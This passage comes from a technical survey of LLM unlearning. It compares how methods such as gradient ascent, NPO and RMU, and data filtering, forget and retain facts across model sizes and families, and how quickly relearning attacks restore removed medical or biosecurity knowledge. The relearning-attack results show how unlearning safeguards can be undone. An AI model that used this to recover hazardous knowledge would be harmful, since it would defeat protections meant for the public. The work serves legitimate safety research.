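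In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured the effect of test format more directly. They unlearned facts about 200 famous people from Llama-3 8B and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell in each format. They used running text for GA and NPO. They used question-answer pairs for refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

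| Method | Questions | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42% | 49% | 20% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% |

Forgetting was strongest in the format closest to the training data. The methods trained on questions did best on questions, and those trained on running text did best on filling in blanks. On a single model, $\tau$ between the method rankings in these two formats was −0.33.

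Refusal training also lowered the probability of correct answers to retain questions by 48 per cent, which means that much of its apparent success came from refusing questions in general. Ye and colleagues saw the model refuse questions about people it was not meant to forget.

### Selective or shallow forgetting

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow. But their unlearning data contained no biographies, so a larger model that stopped answering the forget questions and changed little else did what it was trained to do. One could say that larger models unlearn more selectively.

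Research on image classifiers gives this objection some support. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the width of several networks and tuned each unlearning method separately at each width. Networks wide enough to fit their training data perfectly usually gave the best trade-off between unlearning and accuracy. Unlearning changed these networks' decisions close to the forgotten examples and left them mostly unchanged elsewhere. If wider language models behave similarly, unlearning would work well for changing the answer to one question but, for the same reason, might leave the fact available in any form that the model processes differently.

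*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* attributes part of the problem to the data, since what the model forgets depends on which retain examples are chosen. In the GPT-2 experiment, the biographies of the forgotten people were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so the training data didn't specify whether the model should keep them. A model can also forget too little and too much at the same time. When the same paper tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a wider range of questions, models that had looked successful on a narrower test retained some of the facts they were meant to forget and had lost others they should have kept.

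In the GPT-2 models, the forgetting is fairly clearly shallow rather than selective, at least if the aim is to remove a fact about a person. Krishnan and colleagues have that aim in mind when they give privacy as a reason for unlearning. Selective forgetting would remove Deleon's employer and keep her university. The biography test requires the model to give the employer, so a correct completion shows that the fact is still there. The result can be called selective only if the developer wants to block one kind of question.

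*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) defines a stricter standard, *deep unlearning*, which requires that no one can infer the fact from the model's remaining knowledge. Deleon's biography also says that she works in Issaquah, Washington, where Costco has its headquarters. A model could fail to name her employer in both tests and still name the city, from which someone could infer that she works for Costco.

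It is unclear whether larger models really hide more knowledge and erase less, because the smaller models' lower biography scores might partly reflect general damage. On the 20-million-parameter model, biography accuracy also fell by 10 per cent for the utility group, whose facts were not being unlearned. Damage can easily be mistaken for forgetting in larger models too. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that a Qwen model stopped recalling facts directly but still used them in its reasoning, while a Llama model seemed to forget mainly because unlearning had damaged it more broadly.

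One could check for this by subtracting the utility group's biography loss from the forget group's at each size. If the difference stays constant, unlearning just does less damage overall to larger models. If it shrinks as size increases, unlearning removes less of the targeted facts in particular. The same comparison for Deleon's other facts would show how selective the change is within one person's biography.

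A retrained model would be a better reference point, and training one at these sizes would take little compute. The team could retrain each model on biographies that omit the forgotten employers and measure how often it names the right employer by chance. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) used such a control on an image-and-text model. Of the forget questions they got wrong at first, the unlearned models answered 25 per cent correctly in every new order of the answer options, compared with 6 per cent for the retrained model. The difference suggests that unlearning had left some knowledge in place. *Relearning* offers another check, because training on some forgotten facts should not bring back others that are truly gone, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues.

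The most direct test of the selective reading would add the employer sentences to the forget set and the other biography sentences to the retain set. If larger models then lost the employer in both formats and kept everything else, the original gap would have come mainly from the choice of training examples. If the employer could still be recovered in a third format, such as a true-or-false question with false answers mixed in, and more often in larger models, the case that forgetting becomes shallower with size would be much stronger.

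## How quickly knowledge returns after RMU as models grow

A model can fail every question about a subject and still relearn it far faster than a model that was never trained on it. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on text about the forgotten subject and measure how much text it takes to restore performance. If a little is enough, the knowledge probably survived in some form, even if no change of question format would have revealed it.

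The amount of data an RMU model needs to relearn a subject is most informative when compared with the amount a retrained model needs, because the retrained model has to learn the subject for the first time. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made this comparison at six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their approximate retrained models were trained on data with the unwanted material filtered out. Larger models needed proportionally less data to relearn the material under every method, and RMU's resistance to relearning fell fastest with size.

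Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because models this small know too little about weapons for anyone to measure whether unlearning removed that knowledge. Biology was the related subject that the models were meant to retain. The models were trained on educational web pages, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

### Three kinds of filtering

If a web page about a hydroponic greenhouse mentions salmonella once, document filtering either keeps or drops the whole page. Loss masking keeps the page but excludes medical tokens from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict "salmonella" but still uses it as context for later words. Token removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so it never appears in the model's input.

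This choice matters because medical content is widely scattered. The classifier found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of the documents. The document filter flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical, so it removed a lot of harmless text and still missed some medical text.

Before any relearning, token removal had by far the largest effect. Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering and less than 1/7,000 to match token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

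The second figure is less certain than the first. Compute grows with the square of the parameter count in this kind of training, so 1/7,000 of the compute corresponds to an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any of the six models, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve for ordinary models.

### RMU and the relearning test

Rathi and Radford applied RMU to the ordinary models, with medical papers from PubMed as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. As in the original method, they updated three layers, ending at the middle one. At every size, they used a retain weight of 100, a scale $c$ of 20, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps.

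They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model of the same size. They searched for the best learning rate for this attack at each size, but they had not tuned the RMU defence to each size.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering needed 1.5 times as many relearning tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. The paper's introduction gives filtering's advantage as tenfold, and the section on relearning opens with "up to 10×" before reporting 13×. The smaller number may be a cautious rounding. More importantly, both numbers describe token removal. Document filtering, the usual way to train without a forget set, was only moderately more resistant to relearning than RMU.

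Before the relearning attack, RMU looked like the strongest method because it had the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of token removal. Most of this difference disappeared within a couple of training steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. RMU therefore ranks last by the amount of training needed to relearn the knowledge.

### Steeper slopes

Suppose that the relearning tokens, as a share of pretraining tokens, follow a power law in model size $N$ for both RMU and a filtering method:

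$$s_{RMU}(N) = A\,N^{-a}, \qquad s_{filter}(N) = B\,N^{-b}$$

The gap between them is then

$$G(N) = \frac{s_{filter}(N)}{s_{RMU}(N)} = \frac{B}{A}\,N^{\,a-b}$$

If RMU's line is steeper, $a$ is larger than $b$ and the gap widens as models grow. A gap measured on a small model therefore understates the gap on a larger one.

Rathi and Radford published the lines as curves, without giving the exponents, so this example assumes an invented difference of 0.5 between them. A 13-fold gap at 1.8 billion parameters would then be 2.4-fold at 61 million, 27-fold at 8 billion and 81-fold at 70 billion. Someone who tested only the smallest model would conclude that token removal was a bit more than twice as robust as RMU, and would badly underestimate the gap in the larger models people use.

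The same arithmetic can reverse the ranking. Document filtering was ahead of RMU by a factor of only 1.5 at the largest size, so with the same invented exponents, the two lines would meet at $1.8/1.5^2 = 0.8$ billion parameters. RMU would be more robust below that size.

The six models cover a thirtyfold range of sizes. Extending the lines from 1.8 to 8 billion parameters is a 4.4-fold extrapolation, which seems acceptable for predicting the direction of the trend. Extending them to 70 billion is a 39-fold extrapolation, which is larger than the whole range of the data. If the exponents differed by 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5, the predicted gap would be 20 or 37 at 8 billion parameters, but 39 or 169 at 70 billion.

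The trends might also change as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the filter, or from examples in its prompt, which would reduce filtering's advantage. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested larger filtered models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of papers related to biological weapons. According to Rathi and Radford, its 6.9-billion-parameter model was about ten times more robust than the best safeguards added after training. This result can't be placed on the same trend line because the subject, filter and safeguards all differ, but filtering evidently still worked at that size.

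### Shares and absolute amounts

Larger models need proportionally less data to relearn, but most of that decline may come from their larger training sets. A model with $N$ parameters trains on about $20N$ tokens, so if every model needed the same amount of medical text to relearn, the share would still halve each time the model doubled in size. The smaller share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to attack.

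In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give the absolute amounts for a very similar test, again with medicine and PubMed. Their models have 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Unlike Rathi and Radford, they applied RMU to models already trained with document filtering and retuned it at each size. The table gives relearning tokens in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning seeds. The last column, calculated from the one before it, gives RMU's relearning tokens per million pretraining tokens.

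| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | RMU, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 75 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 38 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 15 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 7 |

The amount of text needed to undo RMU fell by about 12 per cent across these sizes, while that amount as a share of the pretraining data fell tenfold. The target also gets harder as models grow, because a larger ordinary model predicts medical text better and the attacked model has to match it. Larger models therefore relearn efficiently, but an attacker needs roughly the same number of papers at each size. Using the share doesn't change the relative gap between two methods at the same size, because both amounts are divided by the same pretraining total.

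That gap does not grow steeply with model size here. From the smallest model to the largest, relearning took 1.34, 1.43, 1.40 and 1.47 times as much training with RMU added as with document filtering alone. This doesn't really contradict the earlier result. Rathi and Radford's RMU had to suppress medical knowledge that the model had already learned, and that knowledge could come back. Glarou and Jaggi's models had seen little medicine, so an attack had little to recover. Their result shows that RMU adds a small, fairly constant amount of protection to a filtered model.

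Token removal and RMU swap ranks between 113 and 224 million parameters. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings at those two sizes is 0.67, including Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which ranks first at every size. But the swap is another near-tie. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so the two methods' results, 0.16 and 0.17 million tokens, are a quarter of a step apart. The gap at 1.03 billion parameters is more convincing, at about two steps, but the team also raised the share of tokens removed from 15 to 20 per cent at that size.

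Their own method suggests that relearning doesn't have to take so little text. It runs gradient ascent during pretraining, with one step on medical documents for every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text. At 113 million parameters, undoing it took 3 times as much text as undoing filtering, and at 1.03 billion it took 20 times as much. Gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining, tested at 521 million parameters, increased the text needed by only about 5 per cent. The timing apparently matters much more than the loss. Each model had only one pretraining run, though, and even at 1.03 billion parameters, relearning took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 per cent of pretraining.

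### Why RMU's line might be steeper

Tuning could explain some of it. When Glarou and Jaggi searched for RMU's best settings, the retain weight they chose fell from 125 on the smallest model to 50, 25 and then 1 on the largest, and the learning rate fell from $10^{-3}$ to $1.5\times10^{-4}$. They also scaled $c$ to the size of each model's activations. Their data and optimizer differed from Rathi and Radford's, so these values don't apply directly to Rathi and Radford's experiments. But if the best settings change this much across a tenfold range of model sizes, a single configuration for a thirtyfold range probably suits some sizes much better than others.

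Larger models may also relearn quickly because RMU left a larger share of their layers unedited. It updated three layers at every size, which is 43 per cent of the 7 layers in the 61-million-parameter model but only 9 per cent of the 32 layers in the 1.8-billion-parameter model. Neither paper tests this explanation, though it would be easy to do so by increasing the number of edited layers with depth.

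### What the PubMed score measures

Both studies stop counting when the model predicts PubMed papers as well as an ordinary model does, which is a weaker standard than knowing as much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Their filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss was 1.37 higher than an ordinary model's before the attack and 1.54 higher once the PubMed score had recovered. The model had presumably picked up the style and vocabulary of research papers in about three training steps, without learning any medicine that helped with the questions.

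With RMU added, the same measure fell from 5.35 to 1.63, close to its value with filtering alone, so the attack had removed nearly everything that RMU contributed. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the models had been trained on medical text before RMU, so undoing the suppression could restore medical knowledge as well as style. Their token counts may therefore understate filtering's advantage, and a relearning curve for medical questions at each model size would be more informative than the one for PubMed text.

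### Relearning tests with several unlearning methods

Rathi and Radford tested only one unlearning method, RMU, so their result helps rank RMU against filtering but not against other unlearning methods. They chose RMU because it had ranked at or near the top for robustness in earlier tests, but it does poorly on some model families, so its results can't be assumed to hold for other methods. Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent, SimNPO and circuit breakers, which, like RMU, alters internal activations. All three resisted relearning less than RMU did, with a similar loss of general ability. Of the three, they report figures only for gradient ascent, and only at 521 million parameters, so the methods can't be ranked across model sizes.

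*BLADE* (2026) comes closer, with a relearning test on TOFU models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. It fine-tunes each unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and reports that both its own method and a competing one, PDU, perform worse afterward. But training on the forget set teaches the model the facts again, so a recovered answer doesn't show that the fact had survived unlearning.

The scoring also makes the methods hard to compare. *BLADE* reports the percentage drop in a combined score, so a method that falls from 0.97 to 0.20 loses 79 per cent and one that falls from 0.22 to 0.20 loses 9 per cent, though both end with the same score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) has the same problem with accuracy gaps and addresses it by comparing saved models that had forgotten the same amount before the attack.

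The most careful comparison covers only one size per model family. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and a fifth baseline on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them at a time. They gave each method 30 tuning trials and stopped every run at the same amount of disruption to ordinary text. The attacker then retrained the models on examples that were not in the final test, so relearning could not simply teach the test answers.

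Their own method, RepSelect, lowered the probability of forgotten answers after the attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline. They attribute the difference to where each method changes the weights. In the Llama model, a fine-tuning attack put 34 per cent of the weight change they analysed into the 50 directions in which activations on forget text vary most. The baselines put 33 to 41 per cent there, and RepSelect about 6 per cent. The baselines' edits therefore overlap more with the attacker's, which makes them easier to reverse. It is unknown whether this overlap grows with model size. If it does, it would explain RMU's steeper line more directly than the relearning curves do.

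## Model size against model family

A trend across model sizes is convincing only if it is larger than the differences between models of the same size. Models from different families can differ in training data, depth and the scale of their activations, and any of these might change how well an unlearning method works.

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both size and family across six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They invented 60 people, each with written records and about 24 images, such as faces, fingerprints and documents. They fine-tuned every model on 10,050 questions about these people, then had the models unlearn five of the people.

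The forget score is the percentage of 210 direct questions about the five people, such as their ID numbers, that the model still answers correctly. The retain score is the percentage it answers correctly on the same kind of question about everyone else. Before unlearning, all six models scored 98.57 on the forget questions and at least 99.70 on the retain questions, so unequal starting knowledge, which weakened the Llama 3 comparison, is much less of a problem here. Each cell gives the forget score, then the retain score.

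| Method | Qwen3-VL 2B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Llama-3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 94.76, 97.01 | 86.67, 99.39 | 91.90, 99.39 | 97.62, 99.70 | 54.76, 66.45 | 58.10, 90.48 |
| GradDiff | 44.76, 73.25 | 80.00, 88.66 | 77.62, 81.95 | 98.57, 99.74 | 82.86, 98.74 | 89.52, 99.18 |
| NPO | 85.24, 97.01 | 97.14, 99.96 | 97.14, 100.00 | 98.57, 99.74 | 67.62, 83.94 | 98.10, 99.91 |
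| MMUnlearner, language | 40.00, 79.48 | 44.76, 93.68 | 14.29, 64.03 | 42.38, 94.46 | 42.38, 94.55 | |
| MMUnlearner, vision | 32.38, 76.54 | 50.48, 89.78 | 19.52, 62.81 | 25.71, 93.90 | 60.00, 96.84 | |

Huo and colleagues designed MMUnlearner for vision-language models. It uses gradients on the forget and retain sets to choose which parameters to change. One version in the table edits the language part of the model and the other edits the image encoder. The team also tested R2MU, an adaptation of RMU for reasoning models. On the four models with results, R2MU erased nearly everything the fine-tuning had taught, including the facts about the other 55 people.

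GA barely affects the 7-billion LLaVA model, but it removes almost half of the forget answers and a third of the retain answers from the 13-billion one. Llama-3.2-11B is close in size to the larger LLaVA and forgot about as much under GA, but it still answered 90.48 per cent of the retain questions, 24 points more than the 13-billion LLaVA. The LLaVA results alone therefore don't establish that larger models are more fragile.

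The contrast is even clearer with MMUnlearner. Its language version leaves both LLaVA models with a forget score of 42.38 and retain scores only 0.09 points apart. Its vision version leaves the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen with fairly similar forget scores, but their retain scores differ by 31 points.

Size matters within Qwen, but not in a consistent direction. Under MMUnlearner's language version, the 4-billion-parameter model retains more than the 2-billion model, and the 8-billion model retains less than either. The 8-billion model also forgets much more, so it may retain less only because the same learning rate affects it more strongly.

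Whether GA or GradDiff forgets more seems to depend on the model family. GradDiff forgets more on all three Qwen models, and GA forgets more on both LLaVA models and on Llama. GA leads by only two questions on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, while GradDiff leads by 14 points on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen. The same split appears when the models had to forget one person instead of five, wherever the paper gives both scores. GradDiff's lead on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen is of limited value, however, because the model lost retain answers almost as fast as it forgot the target answers.

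### How large the family effect is

The table below compares pairs of models to estimate the effects of model size and model family. Each figure is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, across the methods the two models share. R2MU is excluded because it has no results on the LLaVA models. The first four rows cover eight method configurations, and the last covers five.

| Pair of models | What mainly differs | Forget score | Retain score |
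|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B and 4B | Size | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B | Size | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B | Size | 16.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B | Family | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B and Llama-3.2 11B | Family | 8.6 | 8.2 |

Changing the model family affects the scores about as much as doubling the model size. Size affects forgetting more than family does, while family affects retention more in most of these pairs. The averages are rough because three of the eight configurations are versions of MMUnlearner and the scores apparently come from single runs.

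They also include the effect of untuned settings. Sun and colleagues used one learning rate per method on every model and made a single pass through the data. NPO left at least 97 per cent of the forget answers in place on four of the six models, which suggests that its learning rate was too low. The team had even made NPO stronger than usual by using a model fine-tuned only on the retain set as its reference. That model gives the forget answers low probability, so NPO's weight on each answer starts near 2 instead of 1.

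The number of people to forget can also change the apparent effect of size. With one person to forget, MMUnlearner's language version left 69 per cent of the direct answers on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and 29 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter one. With five people to forget, it left the same percentage on both models.

Sun and colleagues suggest that forgetting is shallower in the larger LLaVA model, based on its answers to indirect questions. After the same method removed equal shares of the direct answers from both models, the 13-billion-parameter model still identified people from their attributes or records 22 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. But both models had scored about 30 per cent on those questions before they learned anything about these people, presumably by guessing or by reading names in the documents. The larger model's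 higher score may therefore reflect less damage to its general ability rather than more surviving knowledge.

### Opposite results on the same LLaVA models

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same two LLaVA models in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* and found that the larger one forgets less. They had noticed that models often fail to learn the facts in vision-language benchmarks properly before unlearning starts, so their own benchmark, ReMem, has only 20 invented people, with 100 images and 100 questions for each. Some questions name the person, and others ask only about "the person in this image", which means the model must first identify the person.

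The team had the model unlearn four of the 20 people. The table gives the percentage of personal details the model still reproduced exactly, first for the forget set and then for the retain set.

| Method | Named, 7B | Named, 13B | Image only, 7B | Image only, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 27.14, 56.70 | 40.00, 68.30 | 28.33, 52.23 | 37.50, 66.52 |
| GradDiff | 28.57, 74.55 | 40.71, 78.12 | 30.83, 69.64 | 39.17, 77.68 |
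| KL Min | 27.14, 56.70 | 40.00, 67.86 | 26.67, 51.79 | 38.33, 67.86 |
| DPO | 42.14, 71.43 | 44.64, 64.73 | 40.83, 63.39 | 54.17, 61.61 |
| NPO | 21.79, 50.45 | 36.07, 62.95 | 20.83, 45.09 | 35.83, 61.16 |

The ranking of methods by forgetting hardly changes with size. It is the same at both sizes on questions that name the person. On the other questions, only GA and KL Min swap places, and they are less than two points apart at either size. The ranking by retention changes more because of DPO, which retains 15 points more than GA at 7 billion parameters and 4 points less at 13 billion on questions that name the person. Kendall's $\tau$ between the retention rankings at the two sizes is 0.5 on those questions and 0.4 on the others.

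Kwon and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to make forget because they store facts more redundantly. A simpler explanation is that the same training changed the larger model less. On named questions, the gap between the retain and forget scores after GA is 30 points at 7 billion parameters and 28 at 13 billion. After NPO, the gaps are 29 and 27. The larger model kept more of both sets, as it would if it had stopped earlier on the same trade-off. This could be tested by continuing to unlearn the 13-billion-parameter model until it had forgotten as much as the smaller one, then comparing the two.

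The same explanation could account for the smaller loss of general ability. The five methods lowered scores on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, by 0.6 to 2.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.3 to 0.7 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. GradDiff scores best on the smaller model and fourth best on the larger one, but all five scores on the larger model are within half a point of each other.

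The two studies disagree about how model size affects forgetting with GA, GradDiff and NPO. With all three methods, the 13-billion-parameter model forgets more than the 7-billion one in Sun and colleagues' tests and less in Kwon and colleagues'. The studies also rank methods differently on the same model. Both ran GA, GradDiff, KL Min and NPO on the 13-billion LLaVA, and $\tau$ between their orders of forgetting (on named questions for ReMem) is only 0.17.

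What the models knew before unlearning explains part of the disagreement. On ReMem, the 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 91.50 per cent of the details before unlearning, and the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 96.37 per cent. With reworded questions and new images, they scored 81.33 and 87.98 per cent. The larger model had learned the facts better, so it probably had more to forget. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the two models had similar scores before unlearning, but both scores were close to 100, which can hide differences in how firmly the models knew the facts.

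The scoring rules also differ, but they are an unlikely cause. Sun and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the correct answer. If the recorded genders are "male" and "female", the reply "female" would count as correct for a man because it contains "male". Also, 41 of their 60 people share the answer "None" for medication, which the model keeps learning from the retain set. Both problems raise the forget score, but they should do so at both model sizes.

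The training schedule seems a more likely cause. Both teams used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for these methods, but Sun and colleagues updated the model after every example, for about 835 updates with GA, while Kwon and colleagues used batches of 64 and five passes, for roughly 40 updates. More updates would explain the heavy damage to Sun and colleagues' 13-billion model, but not why their 7-billion model hardly changed. GA can go from having almost no effect to destroying a model within a narrow range of settings, as it did on the 8-billion Llama when the learning rate doubled. The two LLaVA models may have been on opposite sides of that range. Testing several learning rates would show whether the 7-billion model collapses at a slightly higher one.

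### Text-only models of similar size

Sondej and colleagues tune each method separately for each model, which avoids the problem of shared settings. In one test they put five examples from the forgotten subject in the prompt to see whether these would bring back the unwanted answers. The table gives accuracy on biosecurity questions and the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse, so lower is better. UNDIAL, the fifth rival method, trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.

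| Method | Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | Biosecurity, Qwen3.5-9B | Animal abuse, Llama-3.1-8B | Animal abuse, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.517 | 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.144 |
| GradDiff | 0.394 | 0.094 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| NPO | 0.511 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.079 |
| SimNPO | 0.148 | 0.097 | 0.031 | 0.176 |
| RMU | 0.294 | 0.073 | 0.178 | 0.009 |
| UNDIAL | 0.510 | 0.101 | 0.199 | 0.145 |

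On animal abuse, RMU is nearly useless on Llama, where the harmful answers keep 89 per cent of their original probability, but it is the best of the five methods on Qwen, where they keep 6 per cent. SimNPO works well on Llama, but on Qwen it leaves the harmful answers more likely than they were without any unlearning. Kendall's $\tau$ between the method rankings on the two models is 0 for animal abuse and 0.6 for biosecurity. Size is a very unlikely cause of these differences, because the models differ by only about a billion parameters.

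Each search had only five trials for this test, so an unlucky search could explain some of these results. RMU's results still differ widely between the families with ten examples in the prompt, at 0.186 on Llama and 0.015 on Qwen. A rank reversal as clear as the one between RMU and NPO on Llama 3 can therefore appear with almost no change in size. Family can't directly explain that earlier reversal, since all three models were Llamas, but the reversal may not hold in other families.

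DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the third model, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its size could therefore mean either all of its parameters or only the active ones. Settings also differ by design, and the method proposed by Sondej and colleagues needed learning rates 30 to 100 times higher on mixture-of-experts models. They plot the rival methods' results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite without printing the values, so the methods' exact ranking can't be compared across models. They describe the same pattern as on the other two models. The rival methods could remove little of the biosecurity material without exceeding the permitted disruption to ordinary text, and relearning reversed most of their unlearning on animal abuse.

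In the same study, the overlap between the methods' edits and a relearning attack seems to depend more on model family than on size, although two Llama models are too few to rule out a trend. The study measured how much of the analysed weight change fell in the 50 directions that vary most on forget text, in a layer about a third of the way up the model. For the rival methods, this share was 28 to 41 per cent on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 33 to 41 per cent on the 8-billion one, compared with 50 to 62 per cent on two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Greater overlap in larger models might have explained why RMU becomes easier to undo as models grow, but the 3-billion measurement left out RMU because it edits only a single layer in these tests.

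Families also need different settings. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests a method that shifts a model's activations at inference without changing its weights. To produce similar forgetting on TOFU, the shift had to be 0.2 to 0.3 on Llama, 0.5 on Gemma 4 and 1.0 on Qwen 3.5. The paper attributes this to differences in the scale of the activations, which would also affect RMU's scale $c$. The effect of size differed between families too. The method had the best average score on both Gemma models, but methods that retrain the weights did better on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen.

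Size can still matter more than the version of a model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) used SimNPO to unlearn biosecurity material from three of Google's Gemma models, which ended with similar accuracy on that material, roughly 0.30 to 0.34. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.405 to 0.270 on Gemma-2B and from 0.410 to 0.253 on the newer Gemma-3-1B, both close to guessing, but only from 0.495 to 0.438 on Gemma-3-4B. The MMLU test used 400 questions, for a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the 4B model's advantage is too large to be sampling noise.

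In these studies, switching model families can change the ranking of unlearning methods at least as much as doubling model size. A trend measured in one family is therefore weak evidence about other families, even though it is good evidence about that one. Attributing the trend to size in general would require finding it in at least two families, with each method tuned separately on every model.

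### From vision-language models to text

Vision-language results may apply to text-only models because Sun and colleagues froze the image encoder while teaching the models about the 60 people, so the new facts had to go into the language part. The two LLaVA models also share the same type of image encoder and differ mainly in the size of their language model.

Two thirds of the direct questions come with an image, and a model can forget a fact when asked in text but still recall it when shown an image, or the reverse. After MMUnlearner's language version, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen still answered 25 per cent of the text questions it could answer before unlearning and 48 per cent of the image questions. After the vision version, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered 74 per cent of the text questions and 54 per cent of the image questions. A score that combines text and image questions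 can therefore change with model size even if forgetting on the text questions stays the same.

The warning about family also applies to text, because Sondej and colleagues found equally large differences between text-only models. The two vision-language studies disagree about the direction of the size trend on the same models, so we can't infer a direction for text from them. Scoring the text questions separately at each size would give a closer comparison, but with five people to forget there are only 70 text questions, and the standard error would be as high as 6 points. Detecting anything but a large effect would require more people to forget.

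## What has been tested from 13 to 70 billion parameters and above

The vision-language studies and the DeepSeek-V2-Lite test compared several weight-changing methods on models with up to 16 billion parameters. Such comparisons are rare on larger models. None of the tests below ranks more than two weight-changing methods on a model with 30 billion parameters or more, whether dense or mixture-of-experts, although other work may have done so. Most experiments on the largest models use methods that change the model's input or output instead of its weights.

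### One pair of methods at 34 billion parameters

Li and colleagues ran only CUT, the first version of RMU, on Yi-34B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares RMU itself with UUE, a new projection-based method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat. On both models, UUE led to lower accuracy than RMU on biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU.

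The order is the same at 8 and 34 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence of stability. With two methods, Kendall's $\tau$ can only be 1 or −1, and the orders would agree half the time by chance. The winner is also the paper's own method, which may have been tuned more carefully. The comparison on the smaller Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B also included NPO. At 34 billion parameters, UUE is compared only with RMU, so the ranking has just two places even if UUE counts as a weight-changing method.

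### Four methods on Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters

*UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) tests GA, GradDiff and two versions of NPO on Llama-2-13B. *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning* (Sanyal and Mandal, 2025) lists results for the same four methods on Llama-2 7B. Both papers use TOFU, so the table can show their results side by side. Each cell gives ROUGE-L on the forget set, then on the retain set, after unlearning 5 or 10 per cent of the authors.

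| Method | 7B, 5% | 13B, 5% | 7B, 10% | 13B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.001, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.221, 0.229 |
| GradDiff | 0.019, 0.207 | 0.001, 0.301 | 0.003, 0.491 | 0.004, 0.339 |
| NPO | 0.197, 0.278 | 0.234, 0.237 | 0.201, 0.224 | 0.357, 0.379 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.289, 0.544 | 0.315, 0.409 | 0.238, 0.450 | 0.281, 0.355 |

When 5 per cent of the authors are to be forgotten, the four methods rank the same for forgetting at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and $\tau$ for retention is 0.67. With 10 per cent, $\tau$ drops to 0.33 for forgetting and 0 for retention. In the retention ranking, GradDiff falls from first at 7 billion parameters to third at 13 billion, and plain NPO rises from third to first.

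The gaps at 13 billion parameters are small, so the apparent rank reversal may not be real. The top three retention scores lie within 0.040 of one another, and NPO's score has a standard deviation of 0.067 over three seeds. GA's standard deviation is larger than its mean, so GA probably destroyed the model in some runs but not others. The two teams also prepared their models separately and may have used different settings.

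The 13-billion-parameter model also collapsed on MUSE's news articles, where GA and GradDiff both reduced its scores on the forget and retain questions to zero. NPO with a retain term lowered both scores too far, to 28.8 on the forget questions and 34.3 on the retain questions, each about three quarters of the retrained model's score.

### UCD's two helpers

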